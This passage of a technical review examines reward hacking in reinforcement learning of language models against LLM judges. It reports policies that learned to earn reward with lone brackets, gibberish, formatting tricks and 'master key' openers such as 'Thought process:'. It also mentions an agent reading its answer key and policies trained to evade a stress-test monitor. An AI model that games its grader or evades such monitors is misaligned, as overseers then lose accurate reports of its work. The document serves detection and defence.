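To test that, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullets to existing answers without changing what they said, and then graded them again with the same judge. A second round used GPT-5 to do the rewriting. The table gives the percentage of answers judged correct:

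| Policy (all Qwen3-4B) | Test set | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mixed tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

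The policies that weren't exploiting the judge scored 7 to 13 percentage points higher when GPT-4o rewrote their answers, and 12 to 17 points higher when GPT-5 did. Su concludes that GPT-4o gives higher scores to structured answers, and that the exploiting policy had already learned the style GPT-4o scores highest, so further changes could only lower its score.

Three of the exploiting policy's four results fit this account, although the drops amount to only 2 to 8 answers out of 150. The fourth doesn't fit, because the policy's SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o rewrote its answers, almost as much as the untrained model's score did.

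The rewriting may also change the substance of the answers. GPT-4o answers about a third of SimpleQA questions correctly, and GPT-5 about half. Either model might correct a wrong answer while tidying it up, or add details that make it more convincing. The larger gains with GPT-5 could therefore come from better formatting or from more of the model's own knowledge entering the answers. Running the reference match on the rewritten answers would have helped separate these explanations, but Su reports no such check.

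Other evidence makes it less certain that judges in general favor formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68, but GPT-4o scored only 0.10. These judges compared two answers without a reference, which is a different task from Su's, so both findings may be right.

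Formatting also seems to explain only part of the exploit. Rewriting raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score to 17.3% or 20.0%, about halfway from its original score to the exploiting policy's 31.3%. The invented context may account for some of the rest. Su only added structure. Stripping the headers and bullets from the exploiting policy's answers and checking whether the score fell would have tested the effect of formatting more directly.

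### Changing form and content separately

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this kind of experiment into a monitoring method. For each answer $y$, their software writes five versions with a different format and five with different content but the same format. The format edits include turning paragraphs into bullets or removing headers, and they keep the length within 5%. If $J$ is the judge's score, the average loss from each kind of edit is

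$$\Delta_{\text{fmt}} = \mathbb{E}[J(y)-J(y_{\text{fmt}})], \qquad \Delta_{\text{cnt}} = \mathbb{E}[J(y)-J(y_{\text{cnt}})]$$

The test then calculates how much of the total loss comes from format:

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}+\Delta_{\text{cnt}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags an answer when $G$ is above 0.6. In one example, a sound summary lost 0.08 from format edits and 0.15 from content edits, so $G$ was about 0.35 and the test did not flag it.

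The ratio is harder to interpret when an edit raises the score. One exploiting answer in the same paper had losses of 0.31 and −0.12, which gives a $G$ of about 1.63, even though the paper defines $G$ as lying between 0 and 1.

In Su's case, the format loss was negative for the untrained model because reformatting raised its score, which showed that the judge had a weakness the model wasn't yet using. On HotpotQA, the loss was positive for the exploiting policy because reformatting lowered its score. But on SimpleQA, GPT-4o's rewriting produced a negative loss for the exploiting policy too, so a monitor looking for a positive loss would have missed the exploitation there.

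Akter and colleagues also check that their edits preserve meaning, a safeguard that would have made Su's test more convincing. Each edited version must score as similar to the original on a numerical measure, and a separate model must classify the two as implying each other. People who checked a sample agreed that the meaning was the same 87% of the time.

However, the paper also applies these checks to the content edits, which paraphrase or extract the key information. A sound judge should not change its score much for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, so a small content loss is weak evidence that the judge ignores content.

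*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) defines a valid judge more strictly, as one that changes its verdict when an edit changes the correct verdict and keeps it otherwise. Human annotators decide whether each edit changes the correct verdict. The researchers tested seven judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that left the correct verdict unchanged, though a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% on those edits. They changed their verdicts after only 31.9% of the edits that called for it.

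For factual questions, a developer could make the second kind of edit by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. A judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of how it will respond to such edits. In tests by Hassell and colleagues, three judges graded mathematics answers with 90% to 98% accuracy but detected only 9% to 68% of deliberate degradations. Results also differed by an average of 7.5 percentage points depending on which of two models wrote the degraded answers, compared with only 0.5 points for harmless edits.

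#### How much the stress test detects

Akter and colleagues tested their method on Llama-3 policies trained with preference-based methods on four tasks, including summarisation and long-form question answering. Three people labelled each of 1,200 response pairs. The full system combined the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracked the correlation between judge and human scores and one that checked for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning.

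Overall, 71.7% of the system's flags were right (its precision), and it found 75.2% of the exploiting answers (its recall). The abstract gives higher figures, 74.2% and 78.6%, but in the detailed results these are for one condition, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for summarisation with a GPT-4 judge. Without the stress test, the other detectors reached 68.1% precision and 70.8% recall. The stress test therefore added about 4 percentage points to each measure.

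The abstract also gives 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for reinforcement learning. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported these figures for six detectors that monitored agents in games and simulated control tasks. Those detectors did not rewrite text, so the figures are not evidence that reformatting works.

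By itself, the stress test found 76.4% of exploits that relied on format, but only 14.2% of confident false statements, 11.7% of flattering agreement and 18.3% of invented citations, because false content still earns a high score after the test changes the formatting. Tracking the correlation with human scores found 67% to 71% of these content-based cases, but requires people to rate answers. An invented "Key context" section combines formatting with false content, so a stress test might detect only part of what Su's policy had learned.

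The method adds about 2.1% to training time and needs about 100 human-labelled samples to set up. It becomes less reliable if the policy learns to evade it. When the researchers trained models to keep exploiting the judge while evading detection, the method's precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% and its false alarms rose from 5.1% to 12.3%.

### The replacement judge

In response, Su replaced the grading prompt, which had worked examples and detailed rules for special cases, with a five-line prompt that has the grader check only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference. GPT-4o had graded with some randomness, which Su also turned off. Su has not observed exploitation in any of the many training runs since then, which used various models, data and prompts.

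This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the new judge again grades both the training answers and the test answers. If a policy learned to exploit the judge, both scores would rise. Researchers would still notice a jump to 95% on SimpleQA, but they could easily mistake a gradual rise from 30% to 45% on HotpotQA for real improvement.

The problem was also rare to begin with. If the new prompt changed nothing and each run still had a 1-in-16 chance of exploitation, 16 runs in a row would be clean about 36% of the time. Bringing that probability below 5% would take 47 independent clean runs, and Su doesn't give the number of runs.

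The new prompt may also have closed one loophole and left others open. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern a policy was most likely to exploit, exploitation started later and used a different pattern. Grading the old run's 40 suspicious answers with the new prompt would have shown whether it at least rejects those, but Su reports no such test.

Hand-checking some verdicts is one way to get independent evidence. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) also used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to grade answers to SimpleQA Verified, but checked random samples of the verdicts by hand and found no systematic errors. Su already had the reference match, which would take even less work and could run alongside the new judge at every checkpoint without any further model calls.

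## Re-grading every checkpoint with a second model: mathematics runs

Nearly a year before Su's account, Huang and colleagues did a set of mathematics runs in which a small judge helped supply the reward. At every checkpoint, GPT-4o graded a sample of the policy's answers as a held-out judge. The two judges' scores stayed close in most runs but diverged in those where the policy learned to exploit the small judge.

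### Rules first, then a judge

The reward combined an exact check with a reference judge. A program first compared the policy's final answer with the reference and gave the reward if they matched. If the program rejected the answer, a language model compared it with the reference and could overturn the rejection.

The judge is meant to recover correct answers that the program misses. Huang and colleagues tested three common programs on answers from a strong reasoning model and report an average recall of 86%, so the programs marked 14% of correct answers wrong on average. That figure matches the recall of the simplest program, which mostly compares strings. The Hugging Face program used in the training runs averaged about 93% on the same mathematics data, but only 47% on general-science questions. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of widely used checkers, attributes most of their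 unreliability to whitespace handling. Better string handling can fix only some of the misses, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model judge becomes much more important as answers get harder to verify.

When an off-the-shelf judge with 1.5 billion parameters was used to recover the missed answers, the policy's best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the program alone. Training with the judge took 25.7% longer.

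The rules do not protect against exploitation, though. A lone bracket never matches the reference, so the program rejects it and the judge alone decides whether it earns the reward.

### A second score at every checkpoint

The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. It was trained with GRPO and no KL penalty on DeepScaleR, a collection of short-answer mathematics problems, many from competitions. Each step used 1,024 problems, with eight rollouts per problem.

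Huang and colleagues had also fine-tuned the small judge, hoping to make it more accurate and less prone to overthinking. For the training data, they had GPT-4o label answers to 1,000 problems as right or wrong, had the judge write several assessments of each answer, and kept about 20,000 assessments that agreed with GPT-4o.

At each saved checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 problems sampled from the training set. GPT-4o then received the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and judged whether the two answers were equivalent. Because the problems came from the training data, harder test questions could not explain a gap between GPT-4o's score and the training reward.

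The captions describe the second score as "combining with GPT-4o", which suggests that the program still graded first. In that case both scores count every answer the program accepts, and they can differ only on the rest. Let $u$ be the share of answers that the program rejects, $j$ the share of those that the training judge accepts, and $g$ the share that GPT-4o accepts. Then

$$\text{training reward} - \text{second score} = u\,(j-g)$$

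Suppose the program rejects half the answers, and the judge accepts 10% of those while GPT-4o accepts 8%. The gap is 1 percentage point. Now suppose the policy writes only brackets, so the program rejects every answer ($u = 1$). If the judge accepts 90% of them and GPT-4o accepts 5%, the gap is 85 percentage points.

With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward surged at about iteration 450, but GPT-4o's score did not rise with it. GPT-4o's score later fell steeply, and so did benchmark accuracy. The surge was visible in the reward curve, but only GPT-4o's score showed that it wasn't a gain in correctness. The reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close for the program alone and for hybrids with two other judges, the off-the-shelf model and general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to check answers in many subjects.

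The same judge failed on two more datasets:

| Training data | Scores part at about step | Test | Program alone | With general-verifier | With the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 450 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 400 | Six mathematics benchmarks | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 200 | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

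On the science data, the gap grew to about 0.2, and the policy ended training slightly below its initial score of 36.4%. These repeats make it unlikely that the result is a fluke of one dataset, but they all used the same judge and starting policy.

Most of the exploiting answers were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long string of gibberish. Huang and colleagues print the judge's reasoning for one of each. In the first, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the policy answered "{". The judge filled in the missing number from the reference, described the answer as the set {0.3}, and accepted it on the grounds that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number. In the second, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy answered with a line of random characters. The judge copied out the characters and then pronounced the two answers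 equivalent without comparing them.

The hybrid design also offers a warning sign that takes less compute to check, though Huang and colleagues don't report using it. The program recognizes about 93.5% of correct answers on DeepScaleR, so if the policy is right 55% of the time, an accurate judge should add only about 4 percentage points to the program's acceptance rate. If the judge adds much more, the answers that the program rejected and the judge accepted are worth inspecting. A large increase wouldn't prove exploitation, because a policy can also start to give more correct answers in formats that the program can't read.

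### Why the earlier signals looked good

Before training, the fine-tuned judge seemed better than the model it came from. The test used answers that the Hugging Face program had rejected, because those are the answers a judge grades in the hybrid. The fine-tuned judge accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49% before fine-tuning. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rose from 68% to 73%.

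But the answers in this test came from a strong model that was trying to solve the problems, and such a model is unlikely to submit a bracket or a page of random characters. The test therefore measured how the judge handled real attempts, which are mostly what a policy writes early in training, and included few or no answers like those the policy later learned to write.

Benchmark results were misleading for a different reason. Researchers commonly report a run's best checkpoint, and when a run collapses, that checkpoint comes from before the collapse. On DeepScaleR, the best checkpoint scored 55.6, slightly above the 55.0 for the program alone. Someone comparing those two scores would think the judge gave a disappointing improvement and would not learn that the policy had ended up writing brackets.

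The exploited run looked even better in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the same paper, where its best checkpoint scored 58.1 against 55.1 for the program alone. Nearly all of that advantage came from AMC23, a small set of competition problems, where the policy scored 77.5 with a single attempt at each problem. The revised paper averages 32 attempts, and the AMC23 score drops to 62.2, almost the same as the 62.3 for the program alone. A lucky single pass through AMC23 had made the exploited judge look about as good as the best judge in the study.

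### Accuracy, attacks and the xVerify run

After the collapse, Huang and colleagues tested judges on deliberately worthless answers. They took 471 DeepScaleR problems and gave each judge 13 kinds of fake answer, including empty symbols, random characters and sentences asserting that the answer was correct. The table sets those results beside accuracy on ordinary answers and behaviour in training:

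| Judge | Precision / recall, ordinary answers | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Average of 13 attacks | Training on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf 1.5B | 0.68 / 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 12.3% | Scores stay close |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 18.8% | Scores part at about 450 |
| general-verifier 1.5B | 0.90 / 0.86 | 5.9% | 18.1% | 7.7% | Scores stay close |
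| xVerify 3B | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | Gap below 0.004 |

The judge that failed in training had the highest average attack rate of the four, and accuracy on ordinary answers would not have distinguished it from the others. But attack rates only roughly predict exploitation in training. The off-the-shelf judge accepted nearly a quarter of empty symbols and twice as much gibberish as the fine-tuned one, yet its run showed no exploitation. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to exploit it. That explanation seems doubtful because writing "{" takes no skill. The policy may have written brackets too rarely for training to reinforce them.

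Chance is another possible explanation. Gupta and Joshi describe a different set-up in which a policy was trained ten times against the same kind of judge on mathematics problems, with only the random seed changed. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that became fixed within about 170 steps. When half of the runs can collapse, one clean run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

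The off-the-shelf and fine-tuned judges also had different prompts, which weakens the comparison between them. Only the fine-tuned judge was given the original question. The off-the-shelf judge's prompt included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings, and the printed examples show the fine-tuned judge working without that instruction. Some of the vulnerability that Huang and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning may therefore come from the prompt.

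xVerify, which resisted almost every attack, gives its verdict directly instead of reasoning first. Huang and colleagues ran it in the hybrid to see whether that resistance would hold up in training:

| Step | Training reward | GPT-4o's score | Gap | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 0.0011 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 0.0036 | 15.2% |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 0.0035 | 16.2% |
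| 450 | 0.5244 | 0.5232 | 0.0012 | 19.3% |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 0.0029 | 21.7% |

The gap stayed below 0.004 and did not grow. Accuracy on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, was highest at the end of the run, which continued well past the point where the fine-tuned judge's run had gone wrong.

The gaps are so small that both graders probably scored the same responses. With 1,000 answers and a score near 0.5, sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points, so scores from separate samples would rarely agree to within 0.4 points time after time. Using the same responses makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the two graders disagree on 2% of 1,000 shared answers, the standard error of the gap is only about 0.45 points, and a rise of one or two points becomes noticeable.

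Huang and colleagues recommend judges like xVerify, which answer without reasoning, partly because an attacker can steer a judge's reasoning. The bracket example is consistent with this, since the judge made its error while describing the answer. But xVerify also differed from the fine-tuned judge in size and training data, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of omitting the reasoning. In the next case, the policy completely exploited a much larger judge that also answered with only yes or no.

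### A collapse into "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained the same kind of policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions from a web-derived instruction set. Qwen2.5-72B assigned the reward based on the question, the response and a reference answer, with no rule-based program running before it.

During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting policy surged, despite a small penalty on it. When the trained policy was then given 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of its responses were "Thought Process:", as mentioned earlier, and another dozen stock openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step.", brought the total above 99%. None of these responses contained an answer, yet the judge marked about 90% of them as correct.

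Response length and KL divergence are useful warning signs because training software can record both with very little overhead, but neither measures correctness. A policy may legitimately learn to be brief, and any policy that learns a lot will move away from its starting point. Exploits also don't always shorten responses. In the run by Huang and colleagues, one exploit was a single character and the other a long string, so average length could have risen or fallen depending on the mix of the two.

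The collapse led Zhao and colleagues to measure how often judges accept such responses in general. They chose ten "master keys": a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openers and the word "Solution" in three other languages. They submitted each as the answer to every question in five test collections. None of them answers any question, so the acceptance rate is a false-positive rate. They also compared the judges with human graders on 500 ordinary answers using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

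| Judge | False-positive rate, average | False-positive rate, worst case | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (the training judge) | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

On ordinary answers, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's grades matched people's grades more closely than the 7-billion-parameter model's did, but the larger model was about five times as likely to accept an empty response. Measuring agreement on ordinary answers had again missed this weakness.

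Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges fail because a capable model may solve the question itself and check its own solution, instead of the response it is supposed to grade, against the reference. Their results with the question removed from the prompt support this explanation. The large Qwen model's average false-positive rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K. It fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, and judges often need to see such questions anyway.

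This may also explain why Huang and colleagues, who left the question out of the prompt, found the same 72-billion-parameter model so resistant, with an average attack rate of 1.2%. It strengthens the suspicion that including the question in the fine-tuned judge's prompt contributed to that judge's failure.

More computation at grading time didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason first, then took a majority vote over five verdicts. The large Qwen model's average false-positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the small one's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Blocking known phrases is also a weak defence, because similar ones work. For half of the GSM8K questions, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step."

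Training on examples worked much better. To build Master-RM, the last judge in the table, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The resulting judge almost never accepted a master key, even one absent from its training data. The researchers tested it only on fixed responses, so it is unknown whether a policy could find other weaknesses during training.

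### How far to trust the second grader

In the mathematics runs, GPT-4o compared the policy's final answer with a reference answer, which is easier than judging a solution without one. It did not see the derivation, so a persuasive but wrong one could not affect its grade. Two people following the same grading instructions agreed with GPT-4o at a kappa of 0.93 over 1,000 answers, 200 from each of five datasets, and the lowest kappa for any dataset was 0.91. The paper's first version reported nearly the same agreement from only 200 answers.

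That agreement supports GPT-4o's verdicts on ordinary answers, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would reject an exploit. The Qwen judge had an agreement figure of 0.88 and still accepted "Thought Process:". The run is better evidence that GPT-4o could recognise this exploit. GPT-4o's scores fell as the policy turned to brackets and gibberish, which would not have happened if it had accepted most of those answers.

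GPT-4o was not independent of the training judge, because its labels were used to select the judge's fine-tuning examples. The two models would therefore tend to make the same mistakes, which would shrink the gap. This is no reason to doubt the gap that appeared, but it makes the absence of a gap slightly less reassuring.

A second grader can expose an exploit even if the exploit sometimes fools it too. Across the five collections that Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o accepted "Thought process:" for 1.5% to 28.9% of questions, while the Qwen training judge accepted it for 67.0% to 90.9%. If GPT-4o had re-graded the collapsed run, its score would probably have been far below the training judge's.

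The second model's score can still rise while true accuracy falls. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 53.6% of GSM8K questions, and the Qwen judge accepted it for 90.8%. If a policy that solved 40% of such questions learned to write only that sentence, its true accuracy would fall to zero while GPT-4o's score rose to about 54%. A developer who watched only GPT-4o's curve would see improvement, although the 37-point gap between the graders would reveal the exploit. If both graders accepted an incorrect answer equally often, there would be no gap to detect.

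Errors in opposite directions also cancel out in the gap. A judge that wrongly accepts 20 answers in 1,000 and wrongly rejects 17 others shows a gap of 0.003, the same as a judge that wrongly accepts three and makes no other errors. A developer can avoid this by counting the two kinds of disagreement separately, which requires no additional grading.

Timing also limits the method. The steps Huang and colleagues list for the xVerify run are all multiples of 50. If they saved checkpoints at that interval, the policy could produce about 400,000 rollouts between re-gradings. A new exploit could spread widely in that time, and an early one that affected only a few answers in 1,000 would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement between the graders.

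## Checking a sample of answers exactly

Even when a language model has to grade most of a run, developers can include some questions that a program can also grade. A held-out judge can share the training judge's weaknesses, but a program that compares a number with the known answer will reject a bracket given instead of the number.

An audit subset is a set of prompts whose answers a program can check by rule. The training judge grades these answers like all the others, and its verdict is the reward. The program also grades them, but developers only record its results and don't use them as reward. The share of judge-accepted answers that the program marks wrong estimates the share that exploit the judge.

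The judge's score should remain the reward on the audit prompts, even though the program's verdict is reliable. If the program's verdict were the reward, training would not reinforce exploitation on these prompts, and the audit would provide no information about the prompts that only the judge grades. The judge should also receive the same information on both kinds of prompt. If it received a reference answer only for the audit prompts, its weaknesses there could differ from its weaknesses elsewhere.

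The policy must not be able to access the answers either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on agents that improve themselves using a judge's scores, describes an agent that read the answer key.

Exact checks also work outside mathematics. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses 56,339 prompts with 25 kinds of instructions, such as length limits and required or forbidden keywords, all of which a program can check. For code, a program can run tests that the policy never sees, but the check is only as reliable as the tests. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by programming agents, notes that the test suites it used sometimes leave parts of a program's behaviour untested. Still, no exploit it found on an unambiguous problem passed all the held-out tests, apart from programs built on rough heuristics.

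The record of exact results also helps developers decide which checkpoint to keep. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They compared final answers with a key, but only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. A developer with only the reward curve would have kept the last checkpoint. Kenton and colleagues point out that without true labels, nobody can tell when exploitation begins or when accuracy peaked.

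### A hidden checker every ten steps

Lyu and colleagues ran a hidden exact check in all 36 of their main runs, which used seven judges ranging from 0.5 billion to 35 billion parameters. Twenty-four runs tested four of the judges on hard and easy problems, with three runs for each combination of judge and difficulty. Nine more tested the other three judges on hard problems, and the last three were controls.

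The checker compared the last boxed answer in each response with the reference. Its result matched a blind check by hand on 195 of 200 responses. The other five were correct answers that the policy had not boxed, so the checker slightly understated the policy's accuracy.

The researchers ran the exact check on 200 of the policy's outputs every ten steps. The onset rule described earlier required the rate of one type of accepted error to be at least 5 percentage points above its step 0 level in two consecutive evaluations.

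They subtracted the starting level because a judge makes mistakes even before training. Suppose the starting policy writes an empty phrase in 4.4% of its answers and the judge accepts 90% of those answers. Accepted errors then start at about 4% of outputs. Two more could easily appear by chance in a sample of 200 outputs, and without the subtraction they would bring the rate to the 5% threshold.

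The choice of threshold made little difference. In the 24 runs with the four core judges, a threshold of 5 points detected nine onsets. Lowering it to 2.5 points detected ten, and raising it to 10 points detected the same nine. Once training begins to reinforce a degenerate answer, that answer usually spreads far beyond all three thresholds.

A much smaller sample would have worked almost as well. In each evaluation on hard problems, 28 of the 200 outputs answered MATH questions and the other 172 answered DeepScaleR questions. The onset rule, applied to the 28 MATH outputs alone, found 13 of the 14 onsets in the main runs, each within ten steps of the onset in the larger group. This is encouraging for audit subsets, since exploitation that spread through one collection soon appeared in the other. But both collections contain math problems with whole-number answers, and the degenerate answers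 hardly depend on the question. With only 28 outputs, two more errors are enough to cross the threshold, so a sample this small would raise false alarms if the judge often made ordinary mistakes.

### Exposure: which errors to expect

An exact check finds accepted errors after the policy has produced them. Lyu and colleagues also tried to predict, before training, which degenerate answer a policy would exploit first. They calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded responses of that type to expect in one training step:

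$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of rollouts per step (256 in these runs), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate on that pattern. The researchers estimated FPR by submitting each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. They estimated $\hat p$ from 4,000 responses sampled from the starting policy, about 5% of the number in a full run.

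One of their later runs shows why both factors matter:

| Pattern | Share of the policy's responses | Judge accepts | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that an advanced method proved the answer correct | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Explains why the answer is correct without working it out | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |

The second pattern fools the judge more easily, but the first earns more than twice as many rewards per step. Training therefore reinforces the first pattern more often, and its onset came at step 60. The prediction recorded before training was for this pattern, with a window of steps 44 to 153.

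Exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs with exploitation. The false-positive rate alone identified it in 6, and $\hat p$ alone in 2. Exposure was also correct in six further runs that the researchers designed so that its prediction would differ from that of one of the two factors alone. It was correct in three of the four runs where a rule blocked one pattern.

The false-positive rate predicted whether a pattern would be exploited at all nearly as well as exposure did. Given one pattern that reached onset and one that did not, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97% of the time, and the false-positive rate did so 94% of the time. Exposure is mainly better for predicting which of several weaknesses will be exploited first.

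It also gives a rough idea of when onset will occur. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps to onset. The 1.92 level would probably differ with another batch size or learning rate.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first onset. Six of the runs had a later onset, in which the judge accepted the newer pattern more readily than the earlier one. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, another gains an advantage only if the judge accepts it even more often. In one run, an explanation that showed no working had an exposure of just 0.89 before training, but it reached onset 20 steps after the first pattern and had replaced it by step 300. Developers who looked only for the predicted pattern would have missed the change.

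An exact check can count every accepted error, whatever its form, but the onset rule in this study counted only those that matched one of 14 known patterns. A policy that found a new pattern would not have triggered the rule, even though the total count of accepted errors would have risen.

#### Hard problems and planted answers

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a single accepted answer receives a larger advantage. It occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that combined hard problems with planted patterns, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. An audit subset should therefore include problems that the policy usually fails. Each run used only one difficulty level, so it is unknown whether a policy that learns an exploit on hard problems would also use it on easy ones.

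The largest limitation is that the researchers planted the patterns. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by degenerate ones. Each of the 14 patterns took up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and together they made up about a quarter of the data. The six later runs used only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% combined, which is closer to what an imperfect dataset might contain.

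None of the three control runs, which had no planted answers, showed exploitation in 300 steps, even with the most vulnerable of the core judges. But at 256 rollouts per step, that is only about 77,000 responses. In the DeepScaleR run by Huang and colleagues, which also had no planted answers, the policy produced about 3.7 million responses before the two judges' scores diverged. A pattern too rare to matter in a short run may still be rewarded often enough to matter in a long one.

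### How many answers to check

When a program can check each answer very quickly, developers can check every answer to the audit prompts. They need to choose a sample size when each check takes longer, as with a large set of software tests, or when verifiable prompts are scarce.

If the hacked share is $h$, the probability that $n$ independently sampled accepted answers include at least one error is

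$$1-(1-h)^n$$

Setting this to 95% gives the following sample sizes:

| Hacked share | Accepted answers to check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same table helps to interpret a sample with no errors. If all 59 accepted answers in a sample are correct, the hacked share is probably below 5%, but it could easily be 1%.

Finding one error is weak evidence of exploitation, because every judge makes some mistakes. Developers need to see the hacked share rise, and that takes more answers. To compare two checkpoints with hacked shares $h_0$ and $h_1$, the usual approximation for the number of answers per checkpoint is

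$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\bigl[h_0(1-h_0)+h_1(1-h_1)\bigr]}{(h_1-h_0)^2}$$

The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. For a rise from 10% to 20%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 answers per checkpoint. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430, and detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes about 680.

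Developers compare every later checkpoint with the same starting share, so that share is worth measuring carefully. If they checked enough answers at step 0 to know it almost exactly, checking about 90 answers at each later checkpoint would be enough to detect the rise from 10% to 20%.

Repeated tests also produce false alarms. Half of the 5% false positives are apparent falls, so a run without grader exploitation has a 2.5% chance of showing a false rise at each checkpoint. Over 30 checkpoints, it would produce 0.75 false alarms on average. Requiring two consecutive high readings, as Lyu and colleagues did, removes many of them but delays the alarm by one evaluation.

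#### Why to sample accepted answers

Sampling only accepted answers finds more of the wrong answers that the judge accepted for the same amount of checking. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of rollouts, and 10% of those accepted answers are wrong (the hacked share). A random sample of 200 rollouts would contain about 60 accepted answers, about 6 of them wrong. A sample of 200 accepted answers would contain about 20 wrong ones.

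Developers should also multiply the result by the acceptance rate to get accepted errors as a share of all rollouts, because accepted errors can become more common even while the hacked share falls.

A smaller sample of rejected answers also shows how often the judge rejects correct ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a small labelled set to estimate both kinds of error and corrects the judge's acceptance rate for them. During training, developers would have to re-estimate the error rates at each checkpoint, because they can change as much as they did in Zhou's experiment.

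#### Drawing the sample

These sample sizes are valid only if the answers are independent, but rollouts for the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, then 200 answers, eight from each of 25 prompts, give about as much information as 44 independent ones. It is better to take one accepted answer from each of many prompts and weight it by the number of accepted answers to its prompt.

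Auditing only a small share of each step's prompts limits how quickly the audit can respond. In a run with 1,024 prompts per step, setting aside 2% for the audit gives about 20 prompts, so a sample of 200 takes at least ten steps. With 32 prompts per step, as in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the same share would give fewer than seven prompts in ten steps. A separate evaluation at each checkpoint makes more sense for a run of that size.

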